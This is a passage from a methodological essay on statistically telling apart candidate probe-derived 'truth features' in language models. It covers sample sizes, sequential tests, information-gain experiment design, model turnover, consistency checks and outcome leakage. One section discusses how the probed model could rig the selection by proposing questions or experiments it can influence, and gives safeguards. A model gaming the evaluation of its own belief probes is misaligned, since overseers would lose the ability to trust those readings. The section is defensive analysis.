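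Miller found that this kind of correction can be large. On DROP, a reading test with several questions about each passage, the corrected standard error was 3.05 times the naive one, so the questions carried about a ninth as much information as the same number of independent questions would. On another reading test, RACE-H, the ratio was only 1.10. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites Messing's finding that standard errors in typical evaluations of language models are 40 to 60% too small. At that rate, researchers need about three to six times as many questions as they think to reach a given precision.

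Forecasting benchmarks can multiply questions in the same way. *ForecastBench* (Karger, Bastani and colleagues, 2025) describes the benchmark's original design, in which each dataset question had eight deadlines, from a week to ten years. Questions were also paired, and forecasters had to give a probability for each of the four combinations of answers at each deadline. A single pair therefore required 32 forecasts, all about the same two quantities.

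### More than two candidates

Ten candidates make 45 pairs. Even if all ten were equally accurate, testing every pair at the 5% level would produce about two significant differences. Dividing the 5% by the number of pairs corrects for this, and raises the number of disagreements each pair needs from 47 to 102. The number grows slowly after that. With 1,024 candidates there are more than half a million pairs, but each needs only about 230 disagreements.

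In the odds calculation, the number of disagreements needed also grows slowly with the number of candidates. If one of 1,024 equally likely candidates is right 70% of the time whenever it disagrees with another, it needs about 34 disagreements with each rival, compared with 14 when there are only two candidates. Each doubling of the list adds about two. A single question can count against many rivals at once, so a long list adds few questions if its candidates often disagree.

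Finding the best of many similar candidates is much harder. Aldous simulated a tournament with 300 contestants and 100 questions, in which the contestants' typical errors ranged evenly from 0 to 30 percentage points. A contestant whose typical error was ten points smaller than another's beat that person about 90% of the time. Yet the winner of the tournament was most often around the 100th most accurate contestant, and the most accurate ones never won. The most accurate contestants gave nearly the same forecasts and so got nearly the same score, while a few of the many less accurate contestants got lucky and scored better.

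The simulation assumed that contestants' errors were independent, but Aldous notes that people who see the same evidence tend to err in the same direction. Candidates read from one model probably share many errors, which should make the effect weaker. Even so, it is better to drop the candidates that have clearly lost and look for new questions on which the rest disagree than to pick the top scorer.

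### Stopping as soon as the answer is clear

Outcomes arrive over weeks or months, so researchers will be tempted to check the scores as they go and stop when the result looks significant. With an ordinary test at the 5% level, ten evenly spaced checks raise the chance of finding a difference that isn't there from 5% to about 19%.

Sequential tests allow any number of checks. One such test works like a bet on A. The bet starts with 1 unit of money, and each disagreement multiplies it by 1.4 if A was right or by 0.6 if B was right. If each disagreement is a coin toss, the average multiplier is 1, so the bet makes no money on average, whatever the stopping rule. The chance that the money ever reaches 40 units is then at most 1 in 40. A second bet, on B, works the same way, which keeps the total chance of a false positive at or below 5%. The amount of money at any point is called an e-value,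 and a large one is evidence against the hypothesis that the candidates are equally good.

If A is right on 70% of disagreements, its bet reaches 40 units after about 45 disagreements on average. This is close to the 47 for a single test, and researchers can stop earlier if the results are one-sided. But these multipliers are best for a 70% share. If A is right on only 60%, the money slowly shrinks and the test may never detect the difference. Choe and Ramdas (2021) avoid this in *Comparing Sequential Forecasters* by spreading the money over bets of many sizes.

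Choe and Ramdas's method works with probabilities as well as yes-or-no answers, and it doesn't assume that the candidates' relative accuracy stays constant. It tests whether one forecaster is better on average. Some other sequential tests check only whether a forecaster is ever better, which can mislead. They give the example of a forecaster who is slightly better on Sundays and much worse on every other day. A test of whether this forecaster is ever better would eventually give a positive result. Similarly, a human-belief feature may do better than the model-belief feature on some kinds of question but do worse overall.

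The method needs scores with a fixed range, such as the Brier score or a log score with capped probabilities. It also works best when forecasters make each forecast just before the outcome, whereas frozen probes make all their forecasts at the start. Choe and Ramdas offer separate methods for forecasts made further ahead, but these are more conservative.

The same paper also compared two real forecasters of baseball games, FiveThirtyEight and the Las Vegas betting odds, over 25,165 games. The odds did better, with an e-value of 2,979, but the average difference in Brier score was only between about 0.0006 and 0.0027. The difference became clear only after roughly 10,000 games. No realistic test would separate two candidate truth features whose scores were that close.

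### Candidates that stay tied

Researchers should decide in advance how large a difference they are willing to ignore. A result that isn't significant doesn't show that two candidates are equally good, because the test may have been too small. Showing that they are practically equal requires the whole range of plausible differences to fall within the chosen margin.

In the spring 2026 contest, the bots scored −1.25 against the Pros, with a 95% confidence interval from −4.87 to 2.37, and Metaculus warned against calling this a tie. If Metaculus had set a margin of five points beforehand, the result would have counted as practical equality, but with a margin of two points it would have been inconclusive.

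If two candidates tie, the next step depends on how often they disagree. If they almost never do, researchers can use either one, at least on questions like those in the test. If they disagree often and each wins about half the time, they contain different information, and at most one of them can be the model's own best estimate. Averaging the two might give better forecasts, but it wouldn't show which one, if either, is that estimate. To find out, researchers would need different questions or another kind of evidence, such as the model's own decisions.

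### How real tournaments compare

Most forecasting tournaments are too small to separate forecasters of similar skill. *Wisdom of the crowds forecasting the 2018 FIFA Men's World Cup* (2020) analyses a contest in which 57 people forecast 64 matches. In simulations where the actual winner's probabilities were exactly correct, that person came first only 28% of the time. Raising this to 95% would have taken about 576 matches. The person who came third would have needed about 1,024.

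The Metaculus contests can detect large differences but not small ones. In spring 2025, 93 questions were enough to show that the Pros were better than the bots, because the gap was 20 points. At the end of 2024, the gap was 8.9 points, and Metaculus could not rule out luck (p = 0.079) even with 122 shared questions. The interval for spring 2026 implies that the difference between the teams varied by about 18 points from question to question. Detecting a true gap of 1.25 points with 80% power would then take about 1,660 questions, or more than five years at 100 questions a season and three seasons a year.

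ForecastBench collects outcomes faster. The Forecasting Research Institute puts a system on its preliminary leaderboard once at least 225 dataset questions have resolved, usually after about ten days. That minimum is close to the 230 questions needed to tell a correct 60% from 50%, but the 230 figure assumes that the questions are independent.

The contests are small mainly because people have to answer the questions, a limit that probes don't have. The 1,499 questions that Bosse and colleagues' system produced would include about 75 disagreements between candidates that agree 95% of the time, which is more than the 47 that the paired test needs. But if the disagreements came in groups of ten with a correlation of 0.3 within each group, they would give only as much information as about 20 independent ones. Researchers should therefore count the separate events behind their questions before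 they decide that they have enough.

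## Which costly experiments are worth running first?

When forecasting questions leave two candidates tied, researchers can simply collect more questions. They can't do this with laboratory experiments or clinical trials, since a single one may use up much of the budget, so they need to predict which experiments are likely to separate the candidates. *Optimal experimental design* (Huan, Jagalur and Marzouk, 2024) points out that all such planning assumes that saving on experiments is worth many calculations. That is clearly true here, because running a probe takes very little compute.

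### Expected information gain

The usual measure comes from Lindley (1956), in *On a Measure of the Information Provided by an Experiment*, who wanted to compare experiments by how much knowledge they provide rather than by the decisions they lead to. It starts from entropy, a measure of uncertainty. If pᵢ is the probability that candidate i is the right one, the entropy is

H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

This is 1 bit for two equally likely candidates and zero once we are certain. The expected information gain of an experiment x is

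EIG(x) = H(now) − Σ P(y | x) · H(after y)

where the sum runs over the possible results y. P(y | x) is the probability of the result y, averaged over the candidates according to how likely each is to be right. H(after y) is the entropy that remains after researchers see y and update their odds. A single result can leave them less certain than before, but on average an experiment never does.

Suppose a researcher forecasts which candidate is right, once before the experiment and once after seeing the result. *Maximin Robust Bayesian Experimental Design* (2026) shows that the expected improvement in the forecast's log score equals the expected information gain.

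This is hard to compute in many sciences, and Rainforth, Foster and colleagues (2023) devote much of their review, *Modern Bayesian Experimental Design*, to ways of estimating it. But they note that the main difficulty disappears when an experiment has only a few possible results. For yes-or-no outcomes and a short list of candidates, a spreadsheet is enough to compute it.

### A costly experiment and a cheap one

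Suppose candidates A and B are equally likely to be right, so the entropy is 1 bit. A drug trial costs 50 units. A gives it a 90% chance of success and B gives it 20%, so the average is 55%. If the trial succeeds, the probability of A rises to 0.45/0.55, or 82%, and the remaining entropy is 0.68 bits. If it fails, the probability of A drops to 0.05/0.45, or 11%, which leaves 0.50 bits. The expected information gain is therefore

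1 − (0.55 × 0.68 + 0.45 × 0.50) = 0.40 bits

A cheap experiment costs 2 units and measures whether one mutation weakens a protein's binding. Feature A gives weaker binding a 60% probability, and feature B gives it 40%. If the two features start at even odds, either result moves the odds to only three to two in favor of one of them. Entropy falls from 1 bit to 0.97 bits, a gain of 0.03 bits.

Ginebra (2007), in *On the Measure of the Information in a Statistical Experiment*, says that people usually ignore costs when they choose experiments this way. Ignoring them here would favour the trial, but the cheap experiment provides more information for the money.

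| Plan | Cost | Information (bits) | Bits per 100 units |
|---|---|---|---|
| One drug trial | 50 | 0.40 | 0.8 |
| One mutation | 2 | 0.03 | 1.5 |
| Ten mutations | 20 | 0.25 | 1.2 |
| Nineteen mutations | 38 | 0.41 | 1.1 |
| Twenty-five mutations | 50 | 0.49 | 1.0 |

The advantage of mutations over the trial shrinks as researchers run more of them, because there is less uncertainty left to remove. For 50 units, 25 mutations give 0.49 bits, not 25 × 0.029 = 0.73, but they still beat the trial.

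The table assumes that researchers can find enough different mutations. Measuring the same one 25 times would mostly give the same answer, so the total would stay near 0.03 bits. If only ten suitable mutations exist, the cheap plan stops at 0.25 bits and the trial becomes the better use of a budget of 50. A researcher who always bought the most information per unit of cost would get this wrong, because buying even one mutation would leave too little money for the trial.

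Delay can also reverse the ranking. Suppose every experiment takes a week and each week of waiting costs 1 unit. Measuring nineteen mutations one after another then costs 38 + 19 = 57 units, while the trial costs 51 and provides almost as much information. If the laboratory can measure all nineteen at once, the mutations cost 39 units and rank above the trial again.

### Designs made for telling models apart

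Statisticians have studied a very similar problem in chemistry, where a reaction often has several possible mechanisms, each with its own equation. Box and Hill (1967), in *Discrimination among Mechanistic Models*, proposed a step-by-step procedure that uses the results so far to find the conditions under which the next experiment would best distinguish the models.

According to Meeter, Pirie and Blot's *A Comparison of Two Model-Discrimination Criteria* (1968), Box and Hill wanted to maximise the expected drop in entropy, but this was hard to calculate, so they maximised an upper bound on it instead. For each pair of candidates, the bound adds the Kullback-Leibler divergences between their forecasts in both directions and multiplies the sum by the probabilities of both candidates. It gives 0.90 bits for the drug trial and 0.06 for the mutation. Both figures are at least twice the true expected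 drops, though the order is right. With more than two candidates, the bound can favour an experiment that mainly provides evidence against a candidate that earlier results have almost ruled out.

Herman Chernoff proposed a different rule in 1959. In *Sequential Design of Experiments*, a reprint of that paper, Chernoff (1992) describes research as starting with tentative experiments, which become sharper as the scientist forms a definite view. The rule assumes that the leading hypothesis is right and picks the experiment that would best separate it from its closest rival. When different experiments are needed to separate it from different rivals, the rule chooses among them at random in suitable proportions. Albert (1961), in *The Sequential Design of Experiments for Infinitely Many States of Nature*, credits Chernoff with proving that the rule is asymptotically optimal for a finite list of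 hypotheses, which means that it does as well as possible when it is practical to run a large number of experiments. Early on, the leading hypothesis may be wrong, and the rule then wastes experiments on the wrong comparison.

Meeter and his co-authors simulated both rules on a problem with one odd coin among several ordinary ones. In one set of runs with three coins, Chernoff's rule needed an average of 201 tosses, and Box and Hill's needed 140. A small change to Chernoff's rule, always tossing the coin second most likely to be the odd one, reduced its average to 115. They also compared choosing coins by these rules with picking them at random, using an odd coin that landed heads 45% of the time instead of 50%, a case where the two rules make the same choices.

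| Number of coins | Tosses needed, chosen by rule | Tosses needed, chosen at random |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1,518 | 2,695 |
| 6 | 2,713 | 8,896 |
| 12 | 6,060 | 24,206 |

The savings grow from 44% to 75% as the list gets longer, which suggests that careful design is most useful when a search returns many candidate truth features.

A third approach handles rivals that can adjust themselves to fit the data. Dette, Melas and Shpilev (2013), in *Robust T-optimal discriminating designs*, study a criterion that Atkinson and Fedorov introduced in 1975. It treats one model, η₂, as true and scores a set of experimental conditions by

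T = min over θ of the average of [η₂(x) − η₁(x, θ)]²

Here η₁(x, θ) is the rival's prediction under conditions x, with adjustable parameters θ. Minimizing over θ finds the rival's best fit, and the researcher looks for conditions under which even that fit is poor.

The idea is still useful for frozen candidates, even though they have no adjustable parameters. Suppose that in a series of experiments, B gives 60% whenever A gives 90%, and 40% whenever A gives 10%. Each experiment has an expected gain of 0.09 bits, three times that of the mutation. But a simple rescaling of B's probabilities would make its forecasts identical to A's, so these experiments test only how well researchers calibrated the two probes. Experiments on which the candidates lean in opposite directions don't have this problem.

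### What work with language models adds

Researchers have recently begun using expected information gain to help language models choose experiments. In *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?*, Igoe, Grand and colleagues (2026) gave models a biological hypothesis and 16 related experiments with hidden results, which the models could reveal one at a time. The hypotheses concerned drugs that change gene activity, genes that cancer cells need to survive, and genetic variants linked to human traits.

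Their method estimates the gain from each experiment by having one trained model generate two possible results, one that supports the claim being tested and one that does not. A second trained model estimates how probable the hypothesis would be after each result. The method then averages the entropies that would remain, weighting them by the probability that the claim is true. The first experiment chosen this way reduced entropy by 0.155 bits on average, compared with at most 0.062 bits for models simply asked to pick an experiment and 0.023 bits for random choice.

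This advantage is partly due to Igoe and colleagues measuring entropy with one of their own trained models. The method raised the probability of the correct answer only slightly faster than Claude Opus 5 did. Still, their trained model did no better than the others when asked directly which experiment to run, so the explicit calculation seems to matter more than the model's judgement. It is also unclear how widely a model can learn to choose well without the calculation. *Amortizing Sequential Experimental Design in Reasoning LLMs* (2026) reports that this skill transferred to subjects outside the training data, while *Learning What to Ask and What to Believe* (2026) found no such transfer between tasks.

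*Bayesian Model Discovery with Language Models* (2026) splits the information gain into information about which family of models is right and information about the parameters within a family. An experiment can have a high total gain because it measures a parameter precisely, even if it does little to distinguish the families. This is another reason to fix the signs and calibration constants of all candidate truth features before the freeze date, so that all of the information gained helps to choose between candidates.

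### Choosing several experiments at once

Rainforth and his co-authors say that choosing experiments one at a time usually works better than fixing the whole list in advance, because each result can guide the next choice. This doesn't bias the odds, as long as the candidates stay frozen and each choice depends only on results already observed. But if every trial takes a year, researchers may have to start several before they see any results.

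Ranking experiments by expected gain and running the top few can waste resources, because two tests that are each informative may provide the same information. Suppose A assigns a 90% probability of success to each of two trials, and B assigns 20%. If the trials test unrelated drugs, together they provide 0.61 bits. If they test the same drug on similar patients and always agree, they provide only 0.40 bits, and the 50 units spent on the second trial are wasted. Adding the separate gains gives 0.79 bits in both cases.

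*BatchBALD* (Kirsch, van Amersfoort and Gal, 2019) compared ways of choosing which images of handwritten digits to label for training a classifier. The collection contained three slightly different copies of each image, and taking the ten highest-scoring images in each round worked worse than taking ten at random. The paper's remedy is to score the batch as a whole. The researcher picks the best single experiment, then the one that adds the most information to it, and continues until the batch is full. This guarantees at least 63% of the information in the best possible batch of that size.

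The guarantee requires the results to be independent once we know which candidate is right. Two trials of the same drug aren't, so researchers have to estimate how much they overlap. A probe's forecast for "both trials will succeed" might reveal this, though its separate forecasts for each trial don't. If probe A gives each trial a 90% chance of success, a 90% forecast for both would imply that they always succeed or fail together, while 81% would imply that they are independent. This works only if the probe handles statements joined by "and" sensibly, which researchers should check on cases with known answers.

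Scoring a batch as a whole does not always prevent repetition. *Big Batch Bayesian Active Learning by Considering Predictive Probabilities* (2025) gives an example in which the method of Kirsch and colleagues still picks nearly identical points because the outcomes are noisy.

### When the calculation misleads

Expected information gain assumes that one of the listed candidates is right. Suppose that trials like the one above actually succeed 60% of the time, so that A's 90% and B's 20% are both far off. A's log score would be slightly better on average, and after 50 trials the odds would typically favour A by about 34 to 1, which would look like strong support even though A predicts poorly.

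One remedy is to add an uninformative candidate, such as one that always gives 50%. In this example, it would typically lead A by 100 to 1 after about 16 trials. A base-rate forecast serves the same purpose when most answers are "no".

The choice of experiments can also hide the problem. If researchers assume a relationship is a straight line, the calculation always favors measurements at the two ends, because those give the best estimate of the slope, and nobody collects the measurements in the middle that would reveal a curve. Rainforth and his co-authors warn that an automated procedure can get stuck running similar experiments in this way. *Representative, Informative, and De-Amplifying* (2025) concludes that when the models may be wrong, experiments should also resemble the cases researchers care about and not magnify the models' errors. A simple way to follow this advice is to spend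 part of the budget on experiments on a random sample of those cases.

Even if one candidate correctly predicts the direction of each result, its probabilities may be too extreme. Suppose that, properly calibrated, A and B would have given the drug trial 65% and 45% instead of 90% and 20%. The expected gain falls from 0.40 bits to 0.03, the same as for the mutation, at 25 times the cost. Picking the highest-scoring experiments from a long list makes this worse, because it favors those where the disagreement between candidates is exaggerated.

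Language models make a related error when they interpret results. Igoe and his co-authors found that every model they tested updated more than the evidence justified, by a factor of about eight in the worst case. Researchers can avoid this error by updating the odds with the formula, but the formula relies on the probes' probabilities, so those have to be calibrated first. Researchers can then compute the gain for a range of plausible probabilities and prefer experiments whose gain is still worthwhile at the pessimistic end of that range.

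Atkinson and Fedorov's designs have the same weakness. In a comparison of two dose-response curves, Dette and colleagues found that a wrong guess about one parameter could reduce a design's efficiency below 15% of the best possible. They recommend either averaging over plausible values of the parameter or choosing the design with the highest worst-case efficiency.

Noise causes a different mistake. It is tempting to run the experiment with the most uncertain result, but if both candidates give it 50%, the result is as uncertain as possible and teaches us nothing about which candidate is right. The formula handles this correctly, as an equivalent version of it shows:

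EIG(x) = (uncertainty about the result) − (average uncertainty that would remain if we knew which candidate was right)

The second term removes only the noise that the candidates' probabilities include. Suppose the drug trial's laboratory test reports the wrong result 30% of the time. The test will then report a success with probability 66% if A is right and 38% if B is right, and the gain drops from 0.40 to 0.06 bits. *Robust Experimental Design via Generalised Bayesian Inference* (2025) handles outliers and mistaken assumptions about noise by changing the rule for updating beliefs. In a small programme, it is simpler to measure the error rate on samples with known answers and include it in the calculation.

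Measuring the error rate does not show which candidate is right, so a calculation that looks only one step ahead gives the measurement no value. But if the measurement leads researchers to fix the test, the trial's expected gain returns to 0.40 bits. *Amortizing Sequential Experimental Design in Reasoning LLMs* describes this general problem, in which the best long-term plan begins with a step that provides little information by itself. Researchers can reduce the problem by comparing short sequences of experiments instead of single ones.

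### If the AI proposes the experiments

A capable model may be the best source of ideas for experiments, even if it is the one whose features researchers are testing. Researchers can use the frozen probes to calculate each proposal's expected gain, so they don't have to trust the model's opinion of its own proposals. They should reword each proposal before running the probes on it, because the model's wording could affect the activations.

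The model can't easily rig the choice by selecting convenient questions. The log score rewards honest forecasts, so if the probe accurately reads the model's best estimate, no question gives the human-belief feature a higher expected score under that estimate. The model could propose only questions on which the two features agree, but the low expected gain of those questions would reveal this.

This protection fails if the model writes its proposals using information that the probe can't read from its activations. After long reasoning, a model might recognise questions that its first impression gets wrong, and a probe that reads only the first impression would get them wrong too. The model could also propose experiments whose results it can influence or has already seen. Even an honest model may keep to familiar subjects, which would make its model-belief feature look more accurate than it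 is on other subjects.

Researchers can guard against most of this by mixing experiments the model proposes with some that people suggest and some drawn at random, then scoring each group separately. If a candidate leads only on the experiments the model proposed, they should run more from the other two groups before choosing it.

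## What does waiting for outcomes cost?

Suppose a team writes 200 forecasting questions a week, each with a deadline 90 days away, and two candidate truth features disagree on 5% of them, or ten a week. If the better candidate is right on 70% of these, the paired test needs 47 such questions, which take about five weeks to write. The last of them resolves 90 days later, so the team has its answer about 18 weeks after it started.

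| Share of disagreements the better candidate gets right | Disagreements needed | Weeks to an answer, 90-day deadlines | Weeks to an answer, 14-day deadlines |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 20 | 15 | 4 |
| 70% | 47 | 18 | 7 |
| 60% | 194 | 32 | 21 |
| 55% | 783 | 91 | 80 |

Writing questions faster helps little when one candidate is much better, because most of the time is spent waiting for outcomes. The system that Bosse and colleagues built could produce enough questions in a week, but finding the better candidate would still take 14 weeks. Such a system would save months if the candidates were close, since most of the time would then be spent writing questions.

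It is safer to score each question at its deadline than as soon as it resolves. A question like "Will the minister resign within 90 days?" can resolve "yes" on any day but usually can't resolve "no" until the last. Halfway through, nearly every resolved question of this kind has the answer "yes", so scoring them then would inflate the score of any candidate that leans toward "yes".

### Models change before the answer arrives

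Eighteen weeks is longer than a leading model now stays current. The Chinese technology outlet 新智元, in *平均6天一个新旗舰！大模型更新快到人类跟不上了* (2026), counted 14 flagship models from Anthropic and OpenAI between the start of the year and 22 September, or one every 19 days. The gap between a model and its direct successor is longer, but still under eighteen weeks. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.8 on 28 May, Opus 5 on 24 July and Opus 5.5 on 22 September. An eighteen-week test of Opus 4.8 that began on its release day would have ended after two replacements. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September and its successor 75 days later, on 17 November, as Riley (2026) reported in *OpenAI rolls out GPT-6.2 Astra*.

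Users also switch to new models quickly. *Teams are moving to new models* (Cawley, 2026) reports data from the hosting company Vercel that put the half-life of AI models at six weeks. If that means a model's share of use halves every six weeks, about an eighth of its original share would remain when the test ended. A developer could start the test before release, but only once the model's weights are final.

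The chosen probe can't be moved to the new model as is. If the new model's layers have a different size, the probe's weights don't fit them. Even if the sizes match, separate training will usually have given each activation coordinate a different role, so the old direction has no particular meaning. An update that only continues the old model's training may leave the direction roughly in place, but the team would have to check this and recalibrate the probe. *Detecting (Un)answerability in Large Language Models with Linear Directions*, a 2025 paper, offers a little evidence that recalibration is needed. It used a direction to detect questions that a given text cannot answer, and found that scores along it varied between models and datasets, so the cutoff had to come from validation data.

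Resolved questions can't be reused with a new model either, because its training data may include the answers. Lee, Yang and colleagues (2025) say in *Advancing Event Forecasting through Massive Training of Large Language Models* that this soon makes fixed question sets useless for testing the latest models.

Questions that are still open when a new model is released carry over to it. At 200 questions a week with 90-day deadlines, the team has up to about 2,600 open at any time, and two candidates from the new model would disagree on roughly 130 of them. If the team finds and freezes the new candidates on release day and runs them on all the open questions, about ten disagreements will resolve each week, giving it 47 after five weeks instead of 18. However, the first questions to resolve will have little time left to run, and those whose events happened early will already have dropped out,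 so "no" will be even more common than usual.

Researchers outside the big American companies mostly probe models with downloadable weights, and the best of these are Chinese. 新智元 counted at least 28 flagship models from ten Chinese developers over the same period, or about one per developer every 95 days. That interval is still shorter than 18 weeks, but old weights stay available, so a late result about an open model remains useful evidence about the method.

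### The pull toward questions that resolve soon

To finish within 60 days, about as long as Opus 5 was current, the team in the example would spend 33 days writing and could only use questions that resolve within the other 27. Elections, sport, share prices and interest-rate decisions fit this limit, but on these subjects practised crowds are hard to beat or the model has little basis for a forecast. The limit excludes most questions about whether a drug prolongs life, a school reform raises earnings or a new material lasts. Risks to humanity's survival are an extreme case. In *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022) consider forecasting tournaments a poor fit for these risks because feedback on accuracy is slow and good early proxies are hard to find.

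Drug development is much slower than the release of new language models. Insilico Medicine began a Phase 3 trial of rentosertib, a lung-scarring drug developed using AI, in September 2026, and approval will take three to four years at best. At 2026's pace, Anthropic and OpenAI would release between 58 and 77 more flagship models in that time. The trial's main result should arrive before approval, but probably still long after it matters which probe works on a model from 2026.

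Short deadlines also make the answers more lopsided. If an event has a 25% chance of happening within 90 days and is equally likely at any time, its chance of happening within 27 days is about 8%. This imbalance favours a feature that represents "nothing will change". Bosse and colleagues' instructions for screening questions require that the answer not be almost certain and that people can expect to learn something before the question resolves. Both requirements are harder to meet when the deadline is near.

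A team can limit the bias by reserving part of each batch for questions that resolve in a year or more, then revising its initial choice when they do. But even a year of results is weak evidence of accuracy over decades. Testing on past events would avoid the wait, but the model's training data may already include the outcomes. Researchers have therefore looked for signals that are available immediately and predict later accuracy.

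### Consistency as an early indicator

One such signal is whether a model's forecasts are logically consistent with each other. In *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2025) asked language models logically related questions separately and checked the answers against ten rules. The negation rule requires the probabilities of a statement and its negation to add up to 100%. The conditional rule requires the probability of P times the probability of Q given P to equal the probability of both P and Q. For example, if a bill has a 50% chance of passing one chamber and, if it passes, a 40% chance of passing the other, it should have a 20% chance of passing both.

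They measured each violation by the profit that a trader could guarantee by betting against the forecasts. If a statement gets probability p and its negation gets n, the guaranteed profit is

V = −2 log[√(p(1 − n)) + √((1 − p)n)]

This measure is zero when p + n = 1 and about 0.01 when the two probabilities are 50% and 60%. A second measure gives the violation in standard deviations.

The researchers then compared each forecaster's average violation with its Brier score on 242 questions from forecasting sites and 1,000 questions based on news articles. A positive correlation means more consistent forecasters were more accurate.

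| Rule | Site questions, profit | Site questions, standard deviations | News questions, profit | News questions, standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All ten together | 0.62 | 0.85 | 0.49 | 0.66 |
| Conditional | 0.92 | 0.87 | 0.71 | 0.69 |
| Negation | 0.60 | 0.67 | −0.36 | −0.13 |

These correlations come from only a dozen or so forecasters, several of them the same model with a different prompt. With twelve independent forecasters, a measured correlation of 0.49 would be compatible with a true value anywhere from −0.12 to 0.83. Some of the association reflects general ability. The models' error rates on MMLU, a standard exam for language models, correlated at 0.55 and 0.38 with their Brier scores on the two sets of questions.

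A model can also easily be consistent without being accurate, since answering 50% to every question satisfies the negation rule. When Paleka and colleagues adjusted a model's forecasts to obey certain rules, the forecasts became more consistent on those rules but didn't reliably improve on other rules or become more accurate.

Using consistency to choose among candidate truth features largely brings back the original problem, because the candidates come from a search for consistency. CCS already trains for the negation rule, which didn't predict accuracy on the news questions at all. The conditional rule is more promising because CCS doesn't train on it. A human-belief feature that reproduces ordinary mistakes about probability would break this rule, but a feature that represents the beliefs of careful experts might not. The study compared different forecasters, and nobody has shown that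 the correlation holds among candidates from a single model. For now, the checks seem most useful for dropping incoherent candidates before waiting for outcomes.

The same paper includes 3,000 checks built from 900 questions that resolve by the end of 2028. Once the outcomes are known, researchers could see whether consistency predicts accuracy over several years.

### Predicting other forecasters

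Reciprocal scoring replaces the outcome with other people's forecasts. *Reciprocal Scoring* (Karger, Monrad and colleagues, 2021) proposes dividing forecasters with good records into two groups and rewarding each person for coming close to the other group's median. Anyone who expects the other group to look for the truth then has a reason to look for it too. The method works even for questions that can never be resolved, such as how many lives a policy would have saved.

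To test it, they asked 1,284 people ten questions that would resolve about 25 days later. One group could win prizes for accuracy, another could win prizes for matching a panel of superforecasters, and a third entered a lottery regardless of their answers. The first two groups were about equally accurate, with median error scores of −0.53 and −0.52 (lower is better), and the lottery group did worse, at −0.34. On a second measure, which used each person's whole range of estimates, rewarding accuracy worked slightly better than rewarding agreement with the superforecasters.

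This support is weaker than it looks. *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (2024) points out that the panel's own rewards depended on the true outcomes, and that participants may have assumed the panel knew better than they did. Two groups that had only each other to rely on might do worse.

Karger and colleagues acknowledge that under reciprocal scoring, a forecaster gains by ignoring information that the other group lacks. They propose large teams as a remedy. If each of 50 people has an independent 10% chance of finding a fact, the chance that all 50 miss it is only 0.5% (0.9⁵⁰). But if only the model has worked something out, each person's chance is zero, and a larger team doesn't help. Suppose the model-belief feature gives an event an 80% probability, while the human-belief feature and the panel's median both give it 40%. The human-belief feature gets a perfect score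 whether or not the event happens. Reciprocal scoring therefore rewards predicting human judgement, which researchers had hoped to avoid by using outcomes. A panel of other models would have a similar weakness, since models can learn the same mistakes from the same text.

Reciprocal scoring could still help identify the human-belief feature. If one candidate closely follows the panel's median on questions about the distant future and the others don't, that candidate is probably the one to reject.

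### Early signs in place of the real outcome

Medical researchers who want to know whether a treatment prolongs life often measure a surrogate endpoint, something that changes sooner, such as blood pressure or tumour size. *Surrogate Endpoints in Clinical Trials* (Prentice, 1989) argued that a test of whether treatments differ on the surrogate must also be a valid test of whether they differ on the real endpoint, which requires more than a correlation between the two.

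This requires the surrogate to carry information about the real endpoint. It also requires patients with the same surrogate history to face the same risk whichever treatment they received. If λ is the death rate at time t, S is the surrogate's history up to then and x is the treatment, the second condition is

λ(t | S, x) = λ(t | S)

The condition fails if a treatment affects survival in a way that bypasses the surrogate. *Does the Prentice criterion validate surrogate endpoints?* gives the example of a trial in which drugs that could correct an irregular heartbeat led to more deaths. A surrogate's validity also depends on which treatments researchers are comparing. Prentice thought that blood pressure might work as a surrogate for comparing drugs that lower it, but probably not for comparing drugs that lower cholesterol. Molenberghs et al. (2002) add that the conditions are hard to verify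 and are equivalent to Prentice's definition only for yes-or-no endpoints.

An early sign can replace the outcome of a forecasting question if its errors don't favour either candidate. Suppose candidate A is right on 70% of disagreements, and the early sign agrees with the eventual outcome 80% of the time. If the sign's errors are unrelated to the candidates, A will match the sign on 62% of disagreements (0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.2). The paired test then needs 134 disagreements instead of 47. The early sign is still worth using if it takes three months to appear and the outcome takes four years.

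But suppose the misleading signs all fall on questions where A is right. A then matches the sign on only 50% of disagreements, so the candidates look tied. If 30% of the signs mislead in this way, B matches on 60% and A on only 40%. The misleading signs could easily fall this way when B is the human-belief feature, because people choose surrogates they believe predict the real endpoint. Before the heartbeat trial, a human-belief feature would presumably have rated the drugs as likely to save lives, and the surrogate would have seemed to confirm this.

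Researchers can check for this bias only on questions where they have the early sign, the real outcome and forecasts from the candidates that predate both, so they have to wait for the slow outcomes at least once. Even then, an early sign that is unbiased between one pair of candidates may be biased between the candidates in the next model.

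## How do known outcomes leak into the model or the test?

Researchers could avoid most of the waiting by backtesting, which means testing candidates on events that have already happened. They pick a past date, give the model only what people knew then, and score its forecasts against the recorded outcomes. This works only if the outcomes haven't reached the model, the probes or the questions. Outcomes can leak into these in several ways, and *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* documents most of them with examples.

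### Text from after the cutoff

Developers state a knowledge cutoff to warn users that later information may be missing, but they don't guarantee that the training text contains none. *Pitfalls* gives the example of the August 2024 version of GPT-4o, which has a stated cutoff of October 2023. Asked when Biden met Xi in 2023, the model answered that there was no public record of a meeting. When the instructions before the question gave the cutoff as November 2023, it correctly answered that they met in San Francisco on 15 November, a date that became public only on 8 November. *Pitfalls* concedes that the model could have guessed, because newspapers were already discussing a November visit in October.

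Even specialists disagree about models' knowledge cutoffs. For DeepSeek's V3.2, *Look-Ahead-Bench* (Benhenda, 2026) gives July 2024, while *Simulated Ignorance Fails* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives December 2024. *LLMLagBench* (2025) looks for the dates at which a model's knowledge drops. It puts Grok 3's cutoff a month later than the developer does, and it finds two drops for some models, including Claude Sonnet 4, whose knowledge drops in February 2023 and December 2024.

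A stated cutoff may also cover only the first stage of training. Developers then fine-tune the model on newer material, such as people's ratings of its answers, which can contain traces of later events. With hosted models, the developer's instructions to the model can also reveal later events. The instructions for Claude's app reportedly mentioned Trump's inauguration in January 2025, although the model's cutoff was November 2024.

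A model's release date is a safer limit than its stated training cutoff, since most developers don't change a model's weights after releasing it. Researchers should therefore calibrate probes on questions that resolved after the release date.

### Search results from the future

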